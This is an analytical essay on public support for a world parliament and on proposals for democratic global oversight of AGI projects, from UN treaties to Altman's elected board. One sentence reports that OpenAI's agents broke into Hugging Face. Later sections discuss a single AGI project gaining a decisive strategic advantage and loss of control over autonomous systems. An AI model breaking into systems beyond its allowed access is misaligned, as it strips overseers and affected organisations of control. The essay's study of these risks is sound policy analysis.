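
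Ghassim then told some respondents about the Security Council veto, the World Bank's practice of tying votes to money, and the World Health Organization's main funders. He showed others short arguments for and against calling world politics democratic. Neither the facts nor the arguments changed average opinion.

In the ten countries where Ghassim asked, 73 per cent of people said that citizens like themselves had little opportunity to affect the policies of international organisations. Yet 58 per cent thought those policies worked to their advantage, and this perceived benefit mattered more to their overall verdict. Held treats the lack of a say as a wrong in itself, but many people seem willing to overlook it if they like the results. That may help explain why the campaign has polite support in so many countries but no mass movement anywhere. It also suggests that people might not demand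 a say over AGI until it had harmed them, which could be too late.

### How firm the support is

In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch tested whether people would still support global cooperation if it cost them money. Their plan would limit carbon emissions worldwide, sell permits to polluting companies and share the money equally among all adults. They told 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries that the typical person in their country would lose money. The plan still had the support of 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans.

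To check whether people were just trying to look good, the researchers also asked them how many policies on a list they supported, but not which ones. Only some of the lists included the climate plan. The difference in the average count between lists with and without the plan showed what share of people privately supported it. This was close to the share who supported it openly, so the support seems sincere. But it fell by 11 points among Americans after they read three arguments for the plan and six against. Support for a world parliament could fall too, since its opponents would presumably run a campaign and most people have never heard the case against it.

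Views on international institutions can also change without a campaign. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of people in 31 countries agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, such as pollution, up from just over half a year earlier. Global Nation, which promotes international cooperation, attributes the rise partly to a backlash against American foreign policy.

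Neither of the two main surveys asked whether people would obey a world parliament that had outvoted their country. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, reports a 2019 survey that came closer. It asked 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between hypothetical versions of the UN with different rules. The researchers' Good Authority article, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, reports that the least popular option in every country was to make decisions binding only on states that accepted them. But people in China, Russia and the United States tended to want their own governments to keep the veto, so they apparently like binding rules more when their own country can block them.

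Respondents also preferred a second UN chamber of directly elected members to one of national parliamentarians, though they liked both better than the present arrangement. The campaign plans to begin with a chamber of national parliamentarians.

In one contrary result, Fabre and colleagues found that 58 per cent of Americans who took a side wanted each country's voting rights at the UN and the International Monetary Fund to be proportional to its population. This would leave the United States with about 4 per cent of the votes, though probably few of them worked out that figure. None of these studies shows how people would react to losing a real vote. Their reaction would depend on the kind of trust that critics of global democracy think is missing.

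### What people want for AI

No survey described here asked whether a world parliament should control AGI. In the closest study, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China in mid-2024. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical international agreements on AI, which differed in how many countries joined, who wrote them, how they would be enforced and which problem they covered.

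Respondents preferred agreements that had many members, included some form of enforcement and were led by the UN rather than by the United States, China or the European Union. These preferences favor a global approach, but they don't show that people want a parliament, because governments could write and enforce such an agreement without one. Respondents were also choosing between two agreements, so the results are better evidence of which kind they preferred than of how much they wanted any agreement.

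Mentioning AI in a survey question might not change opinion of a world parliament very much. During the pandemic, Ghassim and Pauli tested descriptions that focused on it, and these drew about as much support as descriptions that listed climate change, poverty and peace. But AGI may divide people in a way that a virus does not, because it could also bring wealth and medical treatments, and because one country is ahead in developing it.

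### Opposition where consent matters most

The United States is also among the countries least willing to accept a world parliament. American support was the lowest of any country in Ghassim and Pauli's study, and only Austria and the United Kingdom were more opposed in Nira's. The United States was also the only one of 20 countries where Fabre and colleagues did not find majority support for a global democratic assembly on climate change, with 48 per cent in favour.

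Ghassim and Pauli found that people in stronger countries tended to be less supportive of a world parliament, perhaps because they expected their country to lose influence. Americans already have a government that could regulate the leading AI companies, so a world parliament would offer them less than it would offer Kenyans, and could reduce their influence.

In the Nira survey, however, more Americans were neutral than opposed. Wording matters in the United States too. Fabre and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ghassim in which at least 55 per cent of people in each of five countries, including the United States, supported a "global democracy" with an elected government and parliament. An American politician who backed the idea might find more voters willing to listen than the headline results suggest.

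But even a modest national majority might not deliver the two-thirds of the US Senate that a binding parliament would need, because every state has two senators regardless of population. The other permanent members of the Security Council would also have to agree. In Nira's results, opponents outnumbered supporters in the three democracies among the five members, the United States, the United Kingdom and, narrowly, France. Supporters were ahead in China and Russia, where voters cannot remove their governments.

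## Proposals for a parliamentary say over AGI

Pollsters have not yet asked people whether they want a parliament with authority over AGI. They would struggle to describe one, because the few proposals for anything like it are mostly only a few pages long. Even so, the proposals differ widely. One adds an assembly to a UN treaty, another has governments write a new constitution for AI, and a third would have let people around the world elect members to the board of a single company.

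### An assembly inside a UN treaty

Democracy Without Borders proposed the plan closest to the existing campaign, in an article that predates the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Under this plan, governments would agree on a framework convention on AI and then on a protocol. A framework convention sets common aims and creates institutions, but leaves most binding duties to protocols, which each state ratifies separately. This approach worked quickly for the ozone layer, where a 1985 convention led within two years to a protocol limiting the chemicals that deplete it. It worked much less well for the climate. Governments agreed on a convention in 1992 and on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005 and the United States never ratified it.

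The AI treaty would create a panel of experts to advise governments and an authority to carry out inspections, including of military AI. A parliamentary body would supervise the whole arrangement. Democracy Without Borders would like this body to be a UN parliamentary assembly. Since none exists, the treaty would set up a separate "AI Assembly" and include a clause allowing a UN parliamentary assembly to take over the work later.

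The article does not specify who would sit in the AI Assembly. Democracy Without Borders envisages filling the UN assembly with members of national parliaments at first and holding direct elections in the long run, so the AI Assembly would presumably also start with members of national parliaments.

The plan also leaves the members' powers unclear. They would provide "oversight, scrutiny and democratic input", which could mean seeing an inspector's report before a company started a large training run, or a year afterwards. It could mean the power to dismiss the head of the inspection authority, as the first European assembly could dismiss the High Authority, or only to question her. Without a firmer list of powers, the plan offers the second grade of institutional voice, the right to be consulted. Even that right would apply mainly to the UN authority, while the AI companies would deal with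 the authority's inspectors.

Members of a dedicated assembly would have time to learn a difficult subject. However, a single-issue assembly could not easily weigh slower AI development against other priorities, such as spending on hospitals, as an ordinary parliament does. It would also be an obvious target for lobbyists, since the AI industry would need to win over only one small group of legislators.

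Democracy Without Borders hoped that a world conference in 2023 would lead to a negotiating committee. The UN has since created a scientific panel, which resembles the first of the three bodies, but has no AI inspectors for an assembly to supervise. Inspections would also need American consent. The Senate accepted foreign inspectors when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but the law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A president could easily make that claim about a visit to a frontier laboratory.

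### A treaty for governments only

A better-connected group has proposed much the same treaty without the assembly. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of the General Assembly's former presidents, convened a panel of experts on AGI. The American futurist Jerome Glenn chaired the panel, whose members included Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Chinese public policy specialist Xue Lan. Their May 2025 report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended that the General Assembly hold a special session on AGI. It also proposed an observatory to give early warning of dangerous developments, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

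Governments would represent their countries at every stage. Each would have one vote in the special session, on non-binding resolutions, and each would decide whether to join the convention. An opposition legislator would take part only if her government put her in its delegation.

How much say governments would have in the agency depends on its design. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its board has 35 member governments and reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the United States always has one. The IAEA can inspect civilian nuclear sites in the United States only because the US government volunteered them, excluding those with direct significance for national security. An AGI agency on the same terms would give other governments the first grade of voice, the right to be informed, except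 about the projects that worried them most.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out a parliament. Governments know how to negotiate a convention, and they can do so without settling whether the world's population is a people or how many seats India should have. If AGI is close, a treaty that takes five years might help, but an argument over seats could stretch that to ten, which might be too late.

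An assembly would probably be easiest to add while governments are still writing the treaty, since international parliaments seldom gain much power later. A group that wanted both a fast treaty and a parliament could ask for a short clause that creates the assembly, gives it a right to see inspection reports, and leaves the allocation of seats for later.

### Guerreschi's constituent assembly

Both plans depend on the UN, where governments usually try to agree by consensus and the permanent members can block any change to the Charter. The Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi looked for a way to avoid these constraints. His March 2024 essay with Savio, *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, takes its model from the founding of the United States.

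In 1786, delegates from five of the thirteen American states met in Annapolis to discuss trade and called for a larger meeting in Philadelphia. The delegates in Philadelphia wrote a constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it, even though the rules then in force required all thirteen to agree to any change.

Guerreschi and Savio wanted to do the same for AI:

1. A small and varied group of states, perhaps only seven, would design the process and draft its rules.
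2. They would recruit dozens of others and convene an "Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications".
3. The assembly would write a charter for a new global organisation, which would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it.
4. The United States and China could join at any point, on equal terms or with somewhat more power than other states.

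Delegates would represent states, and the founding states would decide how delegates are chosen. Guerreschi's initiative described its process as open to direct participation by the world's citizens, but gave few details of how that would work.

By June 2024 the initiative wanted to weight votes at first by population and gross domestic product (GDP), as it explained in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*. Its reasons were that states differ enormously in power and that three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The second is an odd reason to give rich countries more votes, since most of those people live in poor ones. The initiative did not publish a formula, but if population and GDP counted equally, China would have about 17 per cent of the votes, the United States 15, India 11 and Kenya 0.4. Each American would then have about six times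 the voting weight of each Indian, roughly as under Schwartzberg's formula for the UN.

Because the United States and China might stay out, the initiative offered other states reasons to join anyway. The first seven states would get temporary economic and political advantages, and so would private AI companies that joined early. Members would also build a public-private AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion, and its supply chain would eventually not depend on non-members. The laboratory is the most practical part of the plan, because a country with a share in a good model has less to fear if an American company cuts it off. But $15 billion would not buy much at the frontier of AI development. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

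The American precedent is also only a limited guide to AI, where the likely holdouts are the two strongest countries, which could put pressure on everybody else. In the American case, the large states joined early and the last holdout was small. The constitution bound only the states that ratified it. When New Hampshire became the ninth to do so, in June 1788, Virginia and New York were still undecided, and the union could hardly have worked without them. Both ratified within five weeks. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when the other states were able to put pressure on it and the US Senate had just voted to cut off trade with it.

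If the United States did join, other governments would get the third grade of voice, which is a vote on a charter and perhaps on the rules that followed. If it stayed out, they could vote within their own organisation but would have no vote over an American project. They might bargain better as a group, but they could do that as a bloc of buyers without a constituent assembly.

### Why Guerreschi turned to Trump and Xi

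The initiative reported meetings with interested governments, especially African ones, and formal interest from a regional body of more than 30 states. It did not name any state that had joined. Guerreschi and Savio had announced a summit in Geneva for June 2024, but it was moved to November.

In December 2024 Guerreschi launched a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. The name refers to a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) still wanted a constituent assembly, but he now proposed that China, the United States and other powerful states should have a greater say in decisions and a larger share of AI's benefits. He warned against leaving the treaty to Washington and Beijing, arguing that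 nobody else could judge their progress until they published a text and that other countries would not obey strict bans they had no part in writing.

About a year later, Guerreschi had changed course. In an early 2026 funding appeal, he wrote that a treaty signed by a hundred countries would be useless without the United States and China. He doubted that Xi would accept a treaty led by others and was sure that Trump would not. Because he expected superintelligence soon, he concluded that "it is all in the hands of two men". Since Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, the coalition would concentrate on persuading Trump.

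It planned to do so through about a dozen people who might influence him, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Steve Bannon. The coalition made a first "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025 and wrote a strategic memo of more than 350 pages that profiles the people it hopes to win over. Guerreschi still insists that the treaty must prevent superintelligence and serious misuse, and reduce the global concentration of power and wealth.

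Each version of his plan gave the strongest states a larger role, and the last had no assembly at all. The shift is understandable, because his argument about timing is hard to answer for anyone who expects AGI within a few years. Events have also moved roughly in the direction he wanted. Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, and their governments agreed on a regular dialogue, though there is no evidence that his coalition influenced this.

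But the warnings he gave in January 2025 still apply. The two governments have not said what they would tell each other about an incident, so outsiders cannot assess the talks. One of his conditions is that the leaders reduce their own power, and a treaty between the two would give them little reason to do so. The new plan also gives people in other countries no say, at least until their governments are invited to sign.

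His change of mind is only weak evidence that a constituent assembly could never work. The coalition had received $60,000 in total, was spending $7,500 a month and had no paid staff. It was very unlikely to persuade seven governments to found a new world organisation on that budget.

### Altman's elected board

In October 2016, when OpenAI was ten months old, Sam Altman told Tad Friend of *The New Yorker* that he and his colleagues were planning to "allow wide swaths of the world to elect representatives" to a new governance board. The plan needed no treaty. Altman said that if he were not involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

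Altman's plan for an elected board is the closest anyone running a US-controlled AGI project has come to promising foreigners a vote. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shareholders, so its directors could probably have changed how they were chosen without asking investors or Congress. An elected board with full powers could have had a say in the most important decisions: what to train, what values to give it, who may use it and when to stop. But Altman did not explain who would vote, how the company would register them, or whether the new board would replace the existing directors or only advise them.

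A company can hold a worldwide ballot. From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to accept the result if 30 per cent of them took part. In the last vote, 88 per cent of voters opposed the changes, which included ending such votes, but only about 669,000 of a billion users took part, so Facebook went ahead. A vote among OpenAI's users would have had similar problems, and would have left out everybody who does not use its products, including people whose jobs the products might replace.

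OpenAI never set up the elected board. In its 2018 charter, it declared that its main duty was to humanity but did not say how humanity could enforce that duty. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and began taking money from Microsoft. In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that all of humanity should eventually have a part in the board. An elected board would have faced the same pressure from staff and investors that reversed his dismissal five months later.

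OpenAI has experimented with asking the public for advice. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams working on democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. In 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the document where it agreed with them. This consultation is better than nothing, but it falls short of a standing right because company staff chose the questions, decided which answers to adopt, and can stop asking whenever they like.

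The elected board would be harder to create now than when Altman offered it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept control of the board but only about a quarter of the shares. The investors who hold most of the rest would probably object if voters in 190 countries could halt a product they had funded.

The four plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who would sit | How they would get there | What they could decide | Say over a US-controlled AGI project |
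|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy Without Borders' AI Assembly | Probably national legislators at first | Their parliaments would choose them; voters might later | Advice and scrutiny within a UN treaty | Consultation, if the United States joined |
| The UN panel's session, convention and agency | Governments | Each government would appoint its delegates | Recommendations, a treaty text, perhaps an agency's rules | Information for governments, perhaps more if the United States agreed |
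| Guerreschi's constituent assembly | Delegations from states | The founding states would set the rules | A binding charter | A vote for governments, if the United States joined |
| Altman's board | Representatives of much of the world | Direct election | Possibly every major decision at OpenAI | A vote, for as long as the company allowed it |

Altman's plan was the only one that could have worked without the US government, and the only one that would clearly have let ordinary people vote. It would have covered only OpenAI, though, so voters could have chosen to slow that company down but would have had no say over Google or Anthropic.

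### The Inter-Parliamentary Union

Existing associations of parliamentarians have started to work on advanced AI. The largest is the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), with 183 member parliaments. The IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* describes a conference it helped to organise in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 for some 200 legislators, parliamentary staff and experts. In a declaration published by the IPU, the participants refused to accept "the concentration of power in the hands of a few actors" and asked for an equal voice for the Global South. They also asked governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and on red lines that AI must not cross.

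The practical recommendations were more domestic. Parliaments were to assess their readiness for AI, improve public understanding, review privacy and cybersecurity laws, and look into gender bias. These are sensible tasks, but a parliament could complete all of them without affecting AI development at a laboratory in San Francisco.

An IPU committee followed up in Istanbul in April 2026. It counted more than 60 parliaments that had taken significant action on AI, according to the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee called on members to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, name contacts for exchanging information, take part in international talks on AI and get expert help, but it could not require them to do so. In July the IPU (2026) co-hosted an event on parliamentary oversight alongside the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, where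 legislators from Jordan and Romania described what their parliaments were doing. Speakers that week warned that many parliaments, especially in poorer countries, lacked the technical advice they needed to keep up.

Later in 2026 the IPU took up extreme risks from AI. Its page *Artificial intelligence* lists "potential extinction‑level events" among the risks and presents an issue brief on what parliaments can do about extreme risks. An accompanying webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*, covered four: cyberattacks, including on nuclear command systems; help for amateurs making biological or chemical weapons; mass manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous systems. The IPU argues that parliaments should be involved because experts can estimate a risk, but elected representatives should judge how much of it a society will accept.

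That is a good argument, but it supports a stronger conclusion than the IPU draws. Kenya's parliament can decide how much risk Kenyans should accept from a Kenyan power station. If the risk comes from a training run in Texas, the parliament's judgement that it is too high will change nothing unless Kenyan legislators have a part in the American decision or in an international one.

In the week of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's secretary general, Martin Chungong, wrote in *AI is a question of power* that geopolitical competition could leave many countries without a meaningful voice, and that parliaments should be "a standing feature of international AI governance". He did not say what rights they should have. Giving parliaments a seat with the right to question officials would be a modest first step, but an event on the margins of a UN meeting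 does not give them that.

The IPU also lacks the US Congress, the member that would matter most, which left in the late 1990s. Congress is the only legislature that can regulate every American developer. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI, was listed as a speaker for the webinar. Legislators from other countries could try to influence her vote, but only informally, and only if she is willing to listen.

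The Inter-Parliamentary Union can help parliaments act together. If 60 of them passed similar conditions for selling frontier models, companies would find them harder to ignore than 60 different laws. Each parliament would still control only its own market, but it already has the legal power to do so, which a new global assembly would lack.

### The Council of Europe's assembly

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has a longer record on AI. According to PACE's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*, it unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in October 2020 and proposed that the Council's governments support a binding legal instrument, possibly a convention. Such a convention opened for signature four years later, and the United States signed it on the first day.

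Supporters of an advisory assembly could fairly cite this as a success, though PACE cannot take all the credit. Governments had appointed a committee to study the idea in 2019. They also wrote the text, and its exceptions reflect that. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and they have considerable freedom in how they treat private companies. Together these exceptions could cover most of what happens in an American AGI project. In June 2026 PACE's members were still debating how to get enough ratifications to bring the convention into force.

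The occasion was a report by the Italian member Deborah Bergamini (2026), *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*. Most of it concerns disinformation, surveillance and election interference, but it also discusses AI that surpasses people. Bergamini warns that a country that achieved general or "super" AI would pose an unprecedented threat to its rivals. She also thinks countries that control AI infrastructure could use foreign access to AI services as a tool of foreign policy by shutting it off.

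Her draft resolution asks the Council's members and its observers, including the United States, to "consider" red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on super AI. It also asks them to think about regulating AI for defence and national security, which their convention leaves out. These are bolder requests than most governments have made. But PACE cannot order a pause, inspect a laboratory or fine a company, and its resolutions do not bind even the Council's members.

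An assembly that cannot compel witnesses can still gather information. Two OpenAI employees took part in a committee hearing in June 2025, along with representatives of Palantir, an American data company, and Mistral, a French AI developer. This suggests that companies may well accept such an assembly's invitation, at least when refusing would look bad. But they choose whom to send and what to disclose, whereas a national parliament can often order witnesses to appear and punish them for lying.

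Bergamini's draft also calls on all states to consider a new multilateral body that would deal only with AI. The body would develop common standards and a regulatory framework, and involve "all interested stakeholders". The draft does not ask for a parliamentary assembly to supervise the body, or for legislators to have seats on it.

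## Whether a US-controlled AGI project could be made to answer to a global parliament

Apart from Altman's elected board, every plan for a parliamentary say over AGI would need American agreement before it could restrain an American project. Critics of a global parliament can build a short argument on that:

1. A global parliament could bind a US-controlled AGI project only if the United States consented.
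2. The country that leads in AI has little reason to consent.
3. Global institutions change much more slowly than AI does, so the parliament would come too late even if American opinion eventually shifted.

Under current law, a global parliament could bind the United States only with its consent. A UN legislature would need a Charter amendment, which the US Senate can refuse, and a separate treaty would bind only the countries that join it. A company's cooperation would not be enough either, because the US government can overrule the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company briefly withdrew them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). If a global parliament had ordered Anthropic to keep serving foreign hospitals, the company would have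 had to disobey either the parliament or the US government, and only the US government could have prosecuted its directors.

### What Washington has said

The US government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of the technology. Axios (2025) warned that the country might therefore stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. The UN's account of that month's Security Council debate, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, records that the American speaker also called "so-called 'existential risks'" one of the ideological fixations that endanger progress. Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*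 (2026).

By the following September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the Security Council for safeguards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly hopes that the assembly will begin as an advisory body and later gain power, so an administration that shares Kratsios's view has a reason to oppose even a purely advisory one.

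In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and promised not to allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He has argued that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China.

American policy can change. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the 2025 statement contrasts with the positions the United States took under President Biden and in Trump's first term. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and a later president might return to that approach. But that resolution was not binding. Obeying a parliament in which Americans held about 20 of 800 seats would be a far greater concession, and no administration of either party has offered anything like it.

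The second premise is still too sweeping, because powerful countries do accept binding rules when they expect to gain from them. The United States helped found the World Trade Organization in 1995 and complied with many rulings that went against it. It might accept a ban on AI-designed biological weapons if China were bound too. But countries can withdraw their consent. From 2017, under presidents of both parties, the United States blocked the replacement of the organisation's appeal judges as their terms ended, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case.

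### The pace of AI and the pace of reform

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measure progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

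AI may advance much faster than a global parliament could gain power. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. If the current trend continues, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, will grow about sevenfold between the two meetings. The European Parliament took 35 years to gain even a weak role in making law.

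METR's figures could be wrong, but probably not by enough to matter here. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At this rate of doubling, however, that error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months.

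METR has also studied how much AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, for fear of helping competitors. A foreign legislator can therefore read the conclusion but has little means of checking it. Even a right to be informed would have to give a global parliament access to papers that developers regard as trade secrets.

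The third premise is weaker than these comparisons suggest. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* says that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams, but the same procedures can be quick when the great powers want something. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. A parliament would take longer than a resolution because governments would have to agree on seats and hold elections. Even so, most of the delay with past international parliaments came from governments that did not want to give them power.

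The slowness results largely from the missing consent, so an event that changed minds in Washington could ease both problems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a coordinated pause in AI development may become necessary. In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he urged countries to prepare an international agreement before then, because negotiations that began in a crisis would take too long. Supporters of a parliament could follow that advice by drafting its powers now, but they would still depend on a crisis that left time to respond.

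### The first AGI project as a world government

Some people who worry about a US-controlled AGI project think a global democracy is the wrong thing to ask for. Forethought's short note *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, makes this case. They also posted it on a discussion forum as *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026). They describe it as work in progress and hold its recommendations loosely.

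They first ask whom the first AGI will ultimately obey, assuming its makers can get it to obey anyone. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could rewrite the rules. The board would then control both the AGI and any systems the AGI helped to build.

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. If that happened and nobody stopped the project in time, it could gain what MacAskill and Hadshar call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might automate almost the entire economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The people in charge would then be running a world government that no one had voted to create. They could give power back, for example by publishing the models, but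 nobody could force them to.

The likelihood of this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much one project can do without outside help. A private company is the least likely to achieve it, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A government project would be harder to stop, and an alliance of governments harder still, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong rivals outside.

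The idea of an intelligence explosion gained some support during 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes it as a loop in which better AI does more research work, which produces more progress and so better AI. METR's findings at Anthropic convinced him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, but it could still run short later, and he considers an explosion far from inevitable.

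MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that this scenario, if it is a serious possibility, strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary charter. Other countries would get large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. They don't claim that this is the best arrangement overall.

### Why only democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar consider the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia most likely to take part. About 760 million people live in these countries, roughly 9 per cent of humanity. India, Brazil and France are also democracies but are not on the list. MacAskill and Hadshar give three arguments for a coalition of democracies over a global one.

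They argue first that global democracy is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up so much power. Pushing hard for it might even prevent any shared project and leave the United States to go ahead alone, which they think could end in something like autocracy.

The American record supports their view that the United States would refuse, but there is no sign that demands for a world parliament have got in the way of a smaller coalition, because the demands have been too weak. A coalition able to outvote the United States would also meet much the same resistance. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged partner countries at a June 2026 summit to contribute to new breakthroughs through partnerships and not to try to control every layer of the technology themselves. He invited them to take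 part but did not offer to share control. A coalition is therefore more feasible than a world parliament only if the United States keeps most of the power in it.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that global democracy would add little moral diversity. They want decision-makers with varied moral views, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and the group can find compromises. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They add that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither a national nor a global democracy would represent.

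Population size is a poor measure of diversity. Adding 27 million Australians to an alliance of Americans, Canadians and Britons would bring in few new moral outlooks, and fewer than adding the same number of Nigerians. The eight countries also leave out many future people, since none of them is in Africa, where the UN expects more than a third of humanity to live by 2100.

The arithmetic is also no answer to someone who claims a right to take part. White South Africans made up about an eighth of their country's population when apartheid ended in 1994. Extending full political rights to everyone else increased the number of people who held them about eightfold. That is less than one order of magnitude, but hardly anyone would call it small. When women won the vote, electorates typically doubled, which is an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

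MacAskill and Hadshar ask what would make the long-term future go well, which is a different question from who is entitled to a say. But the project they discuss might rule the whole world, and in that case both main principles of democratic inclusion would give Kenyans a claim to a say. Someone could still hold that avoiding autocracy matters more than satisfying that claim. That would be a reason to override it temporarily, and Kenyans could reasonably ask for how long.

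### The survey on strong leaders

Their third argument is that global democracy could increase the risk of authoritarian rule. They report that in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the eight likely members.

The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted anyone who approved of either military rule or a leader free from interference by parliament and the courts. Its headline figure is a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries. The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population. India, where 85 per cent approved, would have about two-fifths of the weight.

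Approving of a strong leader in a survey is also very different from wanting to abolish elections. Most people told Pew that representative democracy was a good way to govern. When Pew asked what would improve democracy in their country, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system. The United States would be the coalition's most powerful member, and Americans are not especially resistant to authoritarian ideas. VOA reported that 26 per cent of them approved of a strong leader and 15 per cent of military rule, higher than in half of the other countries.

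Existing dictatorships are better evidence for the worry than opinion polls. China was not in the survey, but its delegates to a global parliament would probably vote as a bloc.

MacAskill and Hadshar also offer a simple calculation of how a coalition protects against autocracy. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of any one democracy has authoritarian impulses. If leaders from *n* countries would have to act together to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance of that is

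0.2ⁿ

For one country it is 20 per cent. For four it is 0.16 per cent, or about one in 600.

The calculation is deliberately crude, and it assumes that leaders go bad independently, whereas authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. The result also depends on the voting rules. If the United States had more than half the votes and a simple majority decided everything, *n* would be one however many allies had joined. Only a rule requiring several other countries to agree would provide the calculated protection, and that is the kind of rule Washington would be most reluctant to accept.

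### Fixed votes

MacAskill and Hadshar would give each member a fixed share of the votes, weighted in favour of larger countries. They reject one vote per country because it would give small states far too much power. They estimate that about 100 countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States under that system. The number is closer to 60 on current population figures, but their objection still holds. Weighted votes would also be easier for the US government to accept.

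They want to fix the shares because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population extremely fast, through artificial wombs and robot carers or by creating digital citizens. If votes followed population, the country whose population grew fastest could take over.

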